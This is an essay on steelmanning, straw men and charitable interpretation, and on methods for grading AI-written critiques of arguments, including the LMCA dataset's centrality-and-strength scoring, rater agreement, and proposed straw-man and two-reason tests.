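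The economist David Henderson, writing at Econlib in 2021, prefers to answer the argument that people actually make. If somebody says that a higher minimum wage helps the lowest paid and has no downside, he replies that some of those workers will lose their jobs, and waits for a response. He thinks that immediately raising a more sophisticated argument for the higher wage would imply that the other person wanted it regardless of the reasons, and would give them a new rationalisation before the objection had sunk in. He recalls a talk at which a questioner was nodding along to such a reply until a friend in the audience interrupted to ask why Henderson did not address the stronger arguments. The questioner then seemed to drop out of the conversation.

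A commenter on Henderson's post pointed out that people use "steelmanning" to mean either reading someone's argument as generously as their words permit or looking for the strongest arguments on the subject. Henderson's reasons are good for someone talking to the person who made the argument. Another commenter replied that people who want the right answer shouldn't limit themselves to the arguments others happen to have made, which better fits a councillor deciding about a bus lane.

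Noah Smith's objection, that critics of an idea are unreliable guides to its best version, is harder to dismiss. Smith raised it in Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning* to explain turning down a *Washington Post* editor who wanted a series of articles making the strongest case for Donald Trump's economic proposals. Smith opposes mass deportation, and an honest attempt to argue for it might produce a weak argument, such as that it does little good but law and order must come first. Or it might produce one that supporters would disown, such as that deportations would make room for far more legal immigration. Supporters would suspect a trick to make readers think this was their best argument. A critic could instead argue for the idea as a lawyer would, but Smith considers that dishonest, a way of "sanewashing" it.

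The best reply to Smith's first complaint is that it applies only when the critic writes the steelman. Smith accepts that steelmanning can be very fruitful among people who argue in good faith and only want the truth. A model may have no opinion about bus lanes to bias it, but if graders reward it for refuting the version it has just written, training will push it towards versions it can refute. A tester can avoid this by taking the stronger version from a capable supporter of the proposal and asking people who hold the view whether it is fair. Sanewashing is still a worry, because a capable supporter may make a foolish proposal look sensible. To limit this, the tester can name whoever wrote the improved version and never present it as the original writer's.

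An interpreter who repairs an argument can make it stronger by their own standards, which Stevens calls *egocentric* charity, or work out why it seems strong to the person who gave it, which Stevens calls *emic* charity. A critic who cares mainly about the climate might turn the Mill Street proposal into an argument about emissions, and the writer, who wanted shorter journeys, would no longer recognise it. Emic charity avoids that, but it can treat the writer as someone to be understood rather than someone who might be right. Stevens recommends first finding out what the writer meant and then looking for what could be convincing in it, which is also a sensible way to write repaired versions for a test.

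### How an improved argument can wrong its critics

Aikin and Casey call an argument improved in this way an *iron man*. They argue in *Don't Feed The Trolls* that constructing one is sometimes a fallacy, as constructing a straw man is. Their main example is a television interview with the Republican congressman Eric Cantor, whose party held that taxes should never go up and claimed Ronald Reagan as its inspiration. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, asked how that fitted with Reagan's having raised taxes during a recession, and Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised them. A blogger defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan, and accused Stahl of dishonesty.

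Cantor had claimed that taxes never rose, and Stahl was right to question it. The blogger replaced that claim with one that is far easier to defend, that taxes fell overall. This made Stahl's accurate question look ignorant, and so turned Stahl's argument into a straw man.

Two classroom examples show that restating a student's comment as a stronger point can be kind or pointless. A student named Alfredo says that the philosopher John Rawls asks the impossible, because people who know nothing about themselves can't know what they will want. The professor answers that Alfredo is raising an interesting point about how social relations make us who we are. Alfredo hadn't quite meant that, but now knows how to make a better contribution. In another class, a student responds to Descartes's evil demon with a story about a nightmare, some chickens, and cough syrup taken with beer. Aikin and Casey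 think a brief reply to this student is enough.

They offer four rough criteria for when improving an argument is a mistake: the result is clearly unlikely to be relevant or to succeed; the work would take more time than people have, and more important issues need attention; a reply would encourage the speaker to make more bad arguments; or the improved version makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

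The criteria about relevance and time still matter with AI critics, but for a different reason. A model can repair a hopeless argument in seconds, but a person still has to read the result. Discouraging bad arguers matters in a classroom or a comment thread, but hardly at all in a test. The harm to earlier critics matters most, because a grader can cause it without noticing. For example, the writer of the Mill Street proposal might read the critique about speed, see that it is right, and add the new lights and tickets. A grader who has only the revised proposal will conclude that the critic overlooked half of it, and will take marks off for missing changes that the critique itself prompted.

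Lewiński calls the underlying problem the paradox of charity. When an analyst reads either an argument or an objection to it generously, the other looks worse. Being generous to both sides doesn't solve this, so a grader needs a fixed text to grade against.

### Matching the standard to the purpose

Govier's *A Dialogic Exercise* presents the disagreement about charity as a conversation between two invented characters. Charmides studies arguments to find out whether their conclusions are true, and so fills gaps with any plausible premise that improves the argument. Lysis wants to know how well the author supported the conclusion, and adds only what the author believed or was committed to. Lysis accuses Charmides of "taking flights of fancy on the wings of other people's thoughts". Charmides thinks Lysis is pedantic, because the author is often dead and what matters is the truth.

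Whether a critic should answer the best reading of the text or the best available case depends on what the critic is for. Suppose a council has received a proposal for a bus lane. If it wants to know whether the proposal's reasoning holds up, the critic should answer the best reading of the text, because repairing the argument would hide the faults the council asked about. If the council wants to know whether to build the bus lane, the critic should answer the best available case. Govier accepts strong charity for this second purpose, but notes that the stated reasons may then play no part. Govier adds that studying one person's argument about nuclear arms is an inefficient way to learn the truth about the subject, unless that person is exceptional.

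The text as stated and the repaired version have narrower uses. The text as stated matters when its exact wording will bind somebody, for instance if the council plans to print "a quarter faster" in a leaflet. The repaired version is useful when the writer can still revise, because the writer will fix the easy faults first, and objections to them will then be out of date. The best available case takes the most preparation, because somebody has to search for it, write it out and date it, or every grader will have a different one in mind.

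A company can mislead readers if it tests its critic by one standard and reports the result as if it had used another. Suppose it scores the critic on the best reading of each of 200 submitted proposals, finds that the critic usually refutes the main reason given, and announces that the critic "takes on the strongest arguments". A councillor who believes this will take a refutation of the Mill Street text to show that the bus lane is a bad idea, when it may be a good one for reasons the writer never mentioned. The company could also raise the score by collecting worse proposals.

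The reverse mistake penalises good critiques. If the graders judge against the best available case while the company claims to measure how well its critic checks arguments, the critique about speed loses marks for ignoring cyclists. Another critic could write at length about cyclists and score well without telling the council that the figure it was given is wrong. A company that trained a model on these scores would get a critic that responds to arguments nobody had put to the council.

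Graders may also judge the same critique against different versions of the argument. One judges the critique about speed against the best reading and gives it full marks, while another judges it against the repaired version and gives it almost none. Each applies a standard correctly, but the results look like ordinary disagreement, and the average of about half marks is wrong by both standards. Adding more graders won't fix this, so the tester has to give the critic and all the graders the same written version of the argument and publish that version with the score.

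## Scoring a critique by hand: centrality, strength and what they miss

Graders who share the same written version of an argument still need a scale for scoring critiques of it. A single scale from bad to good could give the Mill Street critique about noise, which is right about a minor point, the same score as the critique about speed, which may be half right about a major one. Cooper and colleagues therefore score separately how much the attacked claim matters to the position and how far the critique refutes that claim. They have scored well over a thousand critiques, so there is some evidence on how well the method works.

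### How Cooper and colleagues built LMCA

Cooper and colleagues call their dataset LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each entry consists of a position, a critique of it, and at least one expert's scores. Their 2025 paper describes 442 positions and 951 critiques. Of the positions, 168 come from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Models wrote most of the text of another 68, and the rest come from older datasets or from people who wrote them for LMCA. The subjects include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. By August 2026 the dataset had 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, which Cooper and colleagues share on request.

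Models wrote about half of the 951 critiques. To get some of these, the team generated a large number with models, scored them all with its best model graders, and picked by hand from those the graders disagreed about or rated highly. This is a good way to find hard cases, but it means the share of bad critiques in LMCA can't be used to estimate how often AI critics write bad ones.

The raters do not see a critique's source, except in a few early ratings made before the team hid it, but they can often guess. The team's long critiques are almost always strong, and the model-written ones are weak more often than the rest, so a grader could do fairly well just by recognising prose styles.

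Rating a short critique of a short position takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, 951 critiques would take one person four working weeks. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and all but 16 of the critiques in the larger release. Relying mostly on one rater probably makes the scores more consistent, but if Cooper tends to misread a certain kind of argument, nearly the whole dataset will contain the same mistake.

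### The seven scores

All seven scores run from 0 to 1. *Centrality* is how much the position would lose if the attacked claims were false. *Strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims. Cooper and colleagues count only arguments about the matter itself towards strength, so a critic who answers a case for dualism by reporting that most philosophers reject dualism gets 0. A critic who writes only that the position "does not justify its claims" also gets 0. Calling a particular claim unjustified gets a little credit, and more if the claim already looks suspect.

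*Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true, weighted by how much each statement matters to the critique. *Clarity* is high if a reader who makes an effort can work out what the critique argues, so a dense but rigorous proof can get full marks. *Dead weight* is the share of text that neither argues nor informs, such as a complaint about neglected "complexities" that names none of them. Bad arguments don't count as dead weight. *Single issue* records whether the critique addresses only one point and is not a measure of quality.

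The rater starts the *overall* score at centrality times strength, then adjusts it. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation buried in errors and waffle might get only 0.5.

One of the paper's examples is a position that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critic objected that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique a centrality of 1, because the position would fail if a premise did contain an "ought", and a strength of 0 or 0.1, because the premise only reports what she believes. A better critic found the "ought" in the premise that all her beliefs are true, which means, among other things, that people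 ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique overall scores between 0.95 and 1.

### The share of the position refuted

Centrality has a fairly exact meaning. If it is *p*, then refuting the attacked claims completely would refute a proportion *p* of the position. The rubric contains a small worked case. Suppose a position gives X a 50% chance of being true and gives Y, independently, the same chance, and either one would be enough to establish Z. The chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Z has a 75% chance. If a critic shows that X is false, Z depends on Y alone and drops to 50%. The centrality of the attack on X is therefore

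(0.75 − 0.50) / 0.75 = 1/3

Refuting X and Y together would have a centrality of 1, so the centralities of separate attacks need not add up to the centrality of a combined attack. If Z had needed both X and Y, refuting either one would have had a centrality of 1. Scoring centrality this way keeps a grader who is checking for a weak man from penalising a critic who attacks a small premise that everything else depends on.

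Multiplying by strength allows for critiques that only partly succeed. Say the critic gives a reason to doubt X with a strength of 0.5, so that a reader's confidence in X falls from 50% to 25%. The chance of Z is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. This is a sixth lower than the original 75%, and a sixth equals 1/3 × 0.5.

On Mill Street nobody has probabilities to work from, so a grader would have to estimate. With invented scores, the three critiques might come out like this:

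- Car ban: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- Noise: 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2
- Speed: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The critique about speed gets a strength of only 0.5 because its author names plausible causes of delay without giving any timings. It still scores twice as much as the critique about noise, which completely refutes the minor reason. That is the order we want, but it isn't very secure. Cooper and colleagues found strengths between about 0.2 and 0.8 hard to assign precisely, and raters who differed by less than 0.3 in that range sometimes had no concrete reason for the difference. A grader who gave the critique about speed a strength of 0.25 would score the two critiques equally.

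The car ban example scores high on strength because of how raters treat a critic who attacks something the position does not contain. They judge strength against the claim the critic wrongly attributed to the position, and lower the centrality score instead. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with the AI agent that remembers everything, where the critic took "potentially dangerous" to mean "necessarily dangerous" and offered a harmless agent as a counterexample. Strength is reasonably high if the counterexample is good, but centrality is very low because the position hardly depends on whether every such agent is dangerous. A critic who misdescribes the position at the start but then attacks what it does contain loses no centrality, which fits Lewiński's distinction between setting up a straw man and attacking it.

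The rubric also mostly determines which version of the argument the critic has to answer. Raters read the position fairly literally. Suppose a writer claims only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another. A critic who replies that the first system elects more extremists gets a centrality of 0, because the writer never called that system better overall. When the text is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading that is worst for the critique. So a critic who refuted "a quarter faster" by assuming it covered the whole bus trip would score badly.

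The rubric also lowers a critique's strength if a minor and obvious change to the position would avoid the problem. The exception is a position that proposes a method or an experiment, where a critic who finds a loophole keeps full credit. A tester who uses the rubric on policy proposals should decide beforehand whether they count as methods. If a bus lane does, the speed critic keeps full credit even though new traffic lights might solve the problem; otherwise, the critic may lose some.

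### How far raters agree

To see how much the scores depend on the rater, the team had four people score 52 critiques of 19 positions without seeing each other's scores. A fifth person scored the first 43 critiques and a sixth scored the first 23. The raters then discussed their scores for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were told to change a score in response to an argument, but never just because others disagreed. If all six attended throughout, the discussion took 42 to 48 hours of expert time, on top of the rating itself.

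Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of scores with a weighted sum, which they call a loss. Writing Δ for the absolute difference between two scores, it is

0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

If the rater found the critique very unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count. Two raters who differ by 0.1 on every term have a loss of 0.1. Before the discussion, the raters' average losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for the best model grader in the paper. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the average includes each person's final scores. Cooper had also rechecked most of the scores alone before the meetings, and that alone reduced Cooper's loss from 0.123 to 0.077. A tester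 who doesn't have time for two long meetings could get a good part of the benefit by asking each grader to recheck their scores.

The raters disagreed more elsewhere in the dataset. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first scores was 0.139. This loss should be larger because it compares two individuals rather than one person and an average. Cooper and colleagues allow for this noise when they test models against the ratings, and estimate that even a model with the best possible judgment would score about 85 out of 100.

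The discussion settled most of the large disagreements, leaving no two raters more than 0.3 apart. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was right. The whole method relies on this kind of agreement, so the result is encouraging, but the raters were a few colleagues who shared much of their background. Cooper and colleagues say that other raters might have produced different results.

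Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about a critique of the position that only interference by other people can reduce someone's freedom, so poverty does not. The critic compared somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removes their legs just after birth, and thought it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The paper's printed scores for the strength of this critique range from 0.3 to 0.83, presumably because only some raters shared the critic's intuition.

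The remaining disagreement was about whether an objection was already *priced in*, meaning that anyone who would write the position clearly knows the objection and holds the position anyway. If somebody recommends a policy for its advantages, the reply that it "could have other downsides" is priced in and gets no credit. The disputed case was a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households and compensating them. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The printed strengths for this reply are 0.2, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.7. The disagreement is understandable, because the offer of compensation suggests that the writer knew being moved is a burden, but nothing in the text addresses whether people have a right not to be moved.

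The rule about points the writer has already accounted for is useful for testing whether critics engage with an argument. A critic who tells the Mill Street writer that drivers would lose their parking has only repeated the proposal's first sentence. "The pharmacy would lose customers who drive" is harder to judge, and graders shouldn't have to guess whether the writer had thought of it. The tester can reduce the guessing by including in the position a list of the drawbacks its writer accepts. Cooper and colleagues similarly conclude that positions with more background are easier to rate.

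A critique's strength can also depend on how much of the background debate the rater considers. One position holds that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody in particular. Many people find this view plausible, but philosophers have attacked it at length. A rater could score the critique as it first appears or after considering those attacks. The team tried to balance the two and did not always agree on how.

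### What the product hides

Suppose a fourth critic attacks the claim about speed by writing, "A bus driver I know says the parked cars are no trouble." This critic has found the main reason but has almost no evidence against it, so a grader might score the critique 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The critique of the car ban got 0.045. A tester who sees only these products can't tell which critic misread the proposal and which understood it but had little to say. The misreading is harder for a councillor to catch, because they can see at once that one driver's opinion is thin evidence but have to go back to the proposal to discover that nobody proposed a car ban.

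The two factors are hard to interpret separately because raters often disagree about how to divide the product between them. In one of the paper's examples, the case for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is partly that it lets them vote honestly instead of strategically. The critic describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally but has a strategic reason to vote for only one. One rater scored this critique 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, and another scored it 0.50 and 0.55. The products are 0.32 and 0.28, so the raters nearly agree about how much damage the critique does, though they differ about what it attacks.

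Cooper and colleagues consider this ambiguity so widespread that they don't try to settle disagreements about centrality or strength alone, and they advise against using either score by itself. Their loss formula uses the two scores only as a product, so good agreement on LMCA doesn't show that raters agree about which critiques missed the argument. One grader might consider the critique of the car ban a successful attack on something irrelevant (centrality 0.05, strength 0.9), while another might consider it a hopeless attack on the proposal itself (centrality 0.9, strength 0.05). Both products are 0.045, so the two graders don't differ on this part of the formula.

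The objection about Aunt Dahlia's belief is arguably an example from the dataset itself. The critic misread a report of a belief as an assertion of it. If the premise had asserted that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, the objection would have been a good one, so a rater who followed the rule for wrongly attributed claims could have given it low centrality and high strength. All three raters instead gave it high centrality and low strength. The product of the two scores is close to zero either way, but anyone who searched LMCA for straw men by looking for low centrality would miss this one.

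High centrality can be misleading too. A critique that attacks only the conclusion usually gets a centrality of 1. If a fifth critic wrote, "The shops on Mill Street would lose customers who drive," a grader might score it 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4, the same as the critique about speed. That is a respectable reason to keep the parking, but the critic could have written it after reading only the proposal's first sentence. Similarly, all four raters gave the critique of the housing proposal a centrality of 1, although it did not dispute the position's claims about schools, credit or the tax base.

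Such a critique helps a council decide whether to build the bus lane, but it is much less useful for judging whether the proposal's reasoning holds up. The rule also fits awkwardly with the definition of centrality. When a position is an argument, centrality is supposed to measure how much of the argument's support would disappear, and faster buses are still just as good a reason for the lane even if some customers are lost.

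Finally, failed objections do not lower the product of centrality and strength. Suppose a critic attacks both the speed and the noise claims, a combined target with a centrality of 1, but refutes only the claim about noise. The rubric then sets strength at 0.2, so the product is 0.2, the same as if the critic had discussed noise alone. This is reasonable, because a sound objection refutes just as much when there are bad ones next to it. But a critic could also add the whole passage about the car ban to the critique about speed and still score 0.4. Correctness might not fall either, since every sentence about the car ban is true. Only the overall score might drop a little, if the grader considers the extra passage a distraction. Training a critic on the product would therefore do nothing to remove straw men from critiques that also contain one good objection.

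### Recording what the critic attributes to the writer

One extra entry on the score sheet would address much of this. For each objection, the grader records the claim the critique attributes to the position and marks it as *stated*, *implied* or *absent*.

A claim is stated if the grader can copy out a sentence that makes it. It is implied if the writer could not deny it without taking back something they wrote. The Mill Street proposal doesn't include the claim that faster buses are worth more to the street than the parking, but anyone who recommends swapping one for the other is committed to it, so a critic may fairly attack it. A claim that is neither stated nor implied, such as the ban on cars, is absent. If the critic attributes nothing to the position in an objection, as in the one about the shops, the grader leaves the entry blank.

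| Critique | Claim it attributes to the proposal | Mark | Centrality × strength (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ban | The city should keep cars off Mill Street | Absent | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| One driver's opinion | Buses would run a quarter faster | Stated | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| Noise | The street would be a little quieter | Stated | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 |
| Speed | Buses would run a quarter faster | Stated | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
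| Lost customers | None | Blank | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

The marks separate the two pairs of critiques that the products could not. Writing the claim down first should also make centrality easier to score, because both graders then judge how much the position depends on the same sentence. This is a guess, but it fits with LMCA, where misunderstandings about what a position or critique meant were perhaps the biggest source of stubborn disagreement. In one case the position was a blog post by Oesterheld, one of the raters, and the team still debated what its main conclusion was.

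There is some evidence that the simpler method of asking graders whether a critique contains a straw man works badly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied phrases in research papers that affirm one thing by rejecting another, such as a claim that something "is counted rather than assumed". Four coders judged whether the rejected alternative was a straw man. One coder found 7 straw men and another found 42 in the same 151 phrases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.27 for each pair of coders. Part of the trouble may be the definition, which required coders to decide whether any competent author in the field would seriously hold the rejected view. To do that, they needed an opinion about a whole profession and could not just check a text.

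People seem to do better with narrower questions. *PremiseCheck* (2026) studies reviewers' comments that are factually wrong about the paper under review, such as a complaint that the paper lacks a comparison it actually reports. Two of its authors independently rechecked 178 comments, and their judgments agreed with a model's labels at kappas of 0.76 and 0.77. These kappas measure agreement between people and a model, not between the two people, and a missing comparison is easier to look up than an implied claim. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that graders should be asked to check one thing against one text.

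Researchers have tried something close to the new entry in at least two other settings. In *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025), experts went through 60 reviews of rejected machine-learning papers, picked out the criticisms that disputed a claim, and linked each one to that claim. They found a target claim for 120 of 168 criticisms. The link had to be clear without going through any other claim, and some criticisms were about something broader, so the other 48 shouldn't be counted as straw men. The experts also rated how well each criticism could be tied to the text. The lowest rating, for broad or speculative claims that the reviewer had read into the paper, is close to marking a claim as absent.

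The experts agreed only modestly on the exact targets. In a trial with five reviews, their choices overlapped by 28.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect, or by 45.8 with partial credit for similar wording. They chose from all the claims in a full research paper, many of which were presumably near-duplicates. Two graders who copy out different sentences from a proposal may still both answer "stated". Agreement on the mark alone should therefore be higher, though a tester would have to measure it.

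Graders need the middle category because speakers make many claims only implicitly. For IBM's debating system, Orbach, Bilu and colleagues (2019), in *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal*, gave annotators recorded speeches of about four minutes and lists of general claims, such as that a policy would be good for the economy. The annotators decided whether the speaker made each claim explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Of 3,246 claim-speech pairs, 7% were labeled explicit and 34% implicit, so a grader who accepted only explicit statements would have marked most of the speakers' claims as absent. The middle category probably also leads graders to disagree. Even on the simpler question of whether the speaker made the claim in any form, the average kappa between two annotators was only 0.37, and Orbach and colleagues collected ten answers for each claim-speech pair and used the majority answer.

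### Turning the marks into a straw-man rate

Because a good objection can hide a straw man in the same critique, the tester has to count objections and not critiques. *ReviewScore* (2025) offers a model for the preparation. Its authors had a language model split reviews into separate points and label each as a question, a claim or an argument, and people then checked the labels and scored the points. They ended up with 657 points, and settled disagreements by discussion. The straw-man rate is then

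objections marked absent / objections that attribute any claim to the position

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 critiques contain 250 objections. Fifty raise an outside drawback and attribute nothing to the position. Of the other 200, the graders mark 30 as absent, so the rate is 15%. Dividing by all 250 would give 12%, and a critic could lower its rate by adding complaints about outside drawbacks. If two graders differ, the tester can report a range. For example, if both mark the same 22 objections as absent and disagree about another 16, the rate is between 11% and 19%.

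Medical researchers already keep a similar count for citations, checking whether articles misrepresent the sources they cite. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, earlier summaries of this research found such errors in one in seven to one in four quotations, and counted about half of the errors as major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. A test of critics could use the same division. Turning lost parking into a car ban is a major error, and turning "potentially" into "necessarily" is perhaps a smaller one, although it can still ruin a critique. The medical figures also suggest that people who have the source at hand still misstate it fairly often, so a tester should have the same graders mark some critiques by human experts before deciding that an AI critic's rate of 15% is bad.

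The straw-man rate cannot detect a weak man, which is an attack on a minor point that the argument does contain. The critique about noise describes the proposal accurately, and a critic that attacked only minor remarks, quoting each one accurately, would have a rate of zero. The tester should therefore publish the rate with the average centrality of the claims marked stated or implied and the number of objections left blank.

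## Testing critics on weak and strong versions of the same argument

Average centrality can expose a critic that attacks only minor remarks, but graders have to estimate centrality for every critique, and they often disagree about it. Grading is easier if the tester already knows which reason a position depends on, because graders then only have to note which reason the critic attacked. If the tester knows where a position is flawed, they can fix the flaw and see how much of a critique still applies.

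### Finding out which reason is the main one

When the writer of a position is available, the tester can ask about their reasons. Asking for the main reason may only get the one the writer is proudest of. It is better to ask the writer of the Mill Street proposal whether they would still want the bus lane if buses ran no faster, and then whether they would still want it if the street got no quieter.

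Models write many test positions and can answer the same questions, but their answers need checking. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree about. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model read the scouting reports behind its forecasts and listed the points it expected to matter. For one game it named free throws, but the forecasts actually differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. The predicted points overlapped with the real ones less than they would have if the two lists had been matched at random. Forecasting a game differs from arguing for a bus lane, but the result is a good reason not to let a model certify the main reason of an argument it wrote.

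Experts can also map the premises, marking them as *linked* if they support the conclusion only together, *convergent* if each supports it independently, and *serial* if one supports the next. The map shows whether an attack on a small premise is fair or a weak man.

Writing the argument to order gives the tester the most control, since they choose the reasons and the flaws. But these arguments tend to be tidier than real letters to a council, so a test should also include some real positions whose writers have confirmed the main reason. Even a text written to order needs checking. The tester could show it to ten people who don't know the plan and keep it only if at least nine pick the intended reason.

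### How well models can map an argument

Mapping by hand is slow, so testers will want a model to do some of it. *Argument reconstruction* means writing out an argument's premises, including the unstated ones, and showing how they lead to the conclusion. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) automates this with an engine called GAAR. A language model checks the text for fallacies, drafts the premises and conclusion, and translates them into formal logic. A separate program then checks whether the conclusion follows and deletes premises that no proof uses. The model translates the rest back into English, judges whether the premises are accurate, complete and free of padding, and tries again if they aren't.

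Ryu and colleagues used GAAR to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, websites, a newspaper and language models. The average argument has 269 words and about eight premises, of which 41% are unstated. The unstated premises leave a lot of room for interpretation, and a tester who maps only the stated ones will miss much of what the writer relies on.

All of GAAR's reconstructions in the test were logically valid, against 81% for GPT-5.2, the best of the models that simply received a prompt. Faithfulness to the original text was another matter. A model compared pairs of reconstructions, and GPT-5.2's won 49% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, so the two were about level. (A human expert agreed with 89% of the judging model's decisions in a sample of 120.)

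The perfect score for validity is also less useful than it looks. Most everyday arguments are not deductive, and GAAR makes them valid by adding the all-purpose premise that Govier warned about: if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. This premise joins all the reasons with "and", so the proof fails if any one of them is false. In the Mill Street argument, the premise about quiet becomes as necessary as the one about speed. Such a reconstruction is a good draft list of premises, but someone still has to decide which ones the argument can do without.

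It is less clear whether models can make that decision. In *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025) removed a piece from each of a set of human-drawn argument maps and asked models to choose the missing piece from five options. Their Argument Reasoning Tasks contain 112,212 such questions, scored by F1, which is high only if a model gives most of the right answers and few wrong ones. GPT-4o, the best model overall, averaged about 53 out of 100 on convergent premises and 50 on linked ones. When it had to write the missing piece itself, it scored 26 on 95 examples, often because it copied a sentence that was already there. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The multiple-choice scores also depended on the wrong options. On scientific papers, GPT-4o reached 86 for convergent premises because the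 wrong options came from all over a long text and were easy to rule out.

A newer test shows how easily such scores can mislead. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models passages from an encyclopedia of philosophy and asked for either the conclusion or the premises of an argument. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. But many of the lost points had little to do with reasoning. Models listed several conclusions where the answer key had one, or split a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves, neither of which matched the key. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on the premise questions from 0.51 to 0.66. All five models in the follow-up scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the format that suited each best, though choosing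 the format after seeing the results inflates these scores.

A tester can therefore let a model draft the map, as long as they tell it how many reasons to look for. People should check the result, because about a third of the arguments that a model extracted for Kierans and colleagues' answer key failed expert review. People should also make the final choice of main reason.

### The two-reason test

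No published study appears to have run this test or the repair test described below in quite this form, so both are proposals.

Each position in the two-reason test gives a main reason and a poor reason for the same claim. The tester puts an obvious flaw in the poor reason and one that takes some thought to find in the main reason. In the Mill Street example, the text might say that buses would run a quarter faster, as they did in a nearby town after it built a bus lane, and that the street would be quieter because buses make no noise. A note mentions that the town's high street has no traffic lights. Anybody can refute the claim that buses are silent, but a critic who points out that Mill Street, unlike the town's high street, has traffic lights is challenging the reason the decision depends on.

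The main reason needs a real flaw, or honest critics will score badly. If the speed claim were sound, the best critique would correct the remark about noise and add that the rest of the case stands. A few positions with a sound main reason make a useful control, because a critic who attacks the main reason there too is probably attacking out of habit. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) included clean copies of papers for a similar purpose. For most of the twelve reviewing systems it tested, fewer than 10% of the checks on clean copies produced false alarms.

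The two reasons also have to be convergent, meaning that each supports the conclusion independently. Giving the claim that most people on the street travel by bus as a separate reason would spoil the test, because the value of faster buses depends on it. The tester can move that claim into the sentence about speed. The tester should remove words such as "also" and "a little", because a critic could use them to find the minor reason without thinking about buses.

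Each critic should give only one objection. A critic that can write as much as it likes can attack both reasons, and then we have to infer what it considered important from the order of its points. The benchmark *PRISM* (2026) suggests that order is a poor guide. A system called Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws in research papers and 47% of the minor ones, while individual human reviews found 31% and 25%. Yet all the reviewers, human and automated, scored about 0.97 for putting critical flaws first, so that score could not distinguish between them.

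The result of the two-reason test is the share of critiques that attack the main reason. Suppose that 70 of 100 do. The usual 95% interval is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.70 ± 0.09

or about 61% to 79%. That is clearly better than picking a reason by tossing a coin. It isn't precise enough to rank similar critics, though. If another critic scored 60 of 100 on a separate set of positions, the interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 23 percentage points, and the two might be equally good.

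Every position should appear twice, once with the main reason first and once with it last. Suppose the 100 critiques come from 50 positions, and a critic attacks the main reason in 48 of the 50 copies where it comes first but only 22 of the 50 where it comes last. The total is still 70, but this critic mostly attacks whatever it reads first, so it would be of little use to a councillor whose correspondents save their best point for the end.

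Using each position twice can also widen the interval. If critics chose the same reason in both orders every time, the 100 critiques would contain only 50 independent results, and the interval would be about 57% to 83%. Kwon (2026) describes a similar problem in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. Kwon planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran each reviewing set-up three times on every piece. One set-up found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the runs were independent, the probability of a gap that large occurring by chance would be 0.017. But the three runs on each piece usually gave the same result, and when Kwon treated the pieces as the units, the probability rose to 0.0625, above the customary limit of 0.05. Kwon concludes that the study needed 12 to 25 pieces of code instead of more runs.

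Zubeldia and colleagues avoid this by drawing whole papers at random when they compute their intervals, and *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) groups its results by planted error. A tester with a fixed budget should nearly always add more positions before adding more critiques of each one.

### What studies with planted flaws have found

Several studies resemble the two-reason test. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) labelled what each comment was about in expert and model reviews of 685 papers. The models concentrated on methods and experiments and tended to overlook novelty and the choice of problem. This is the same kind of count, but nobody had established which part of each paper mattered most, so the models' difference from the experts is not necessarily a mistake.

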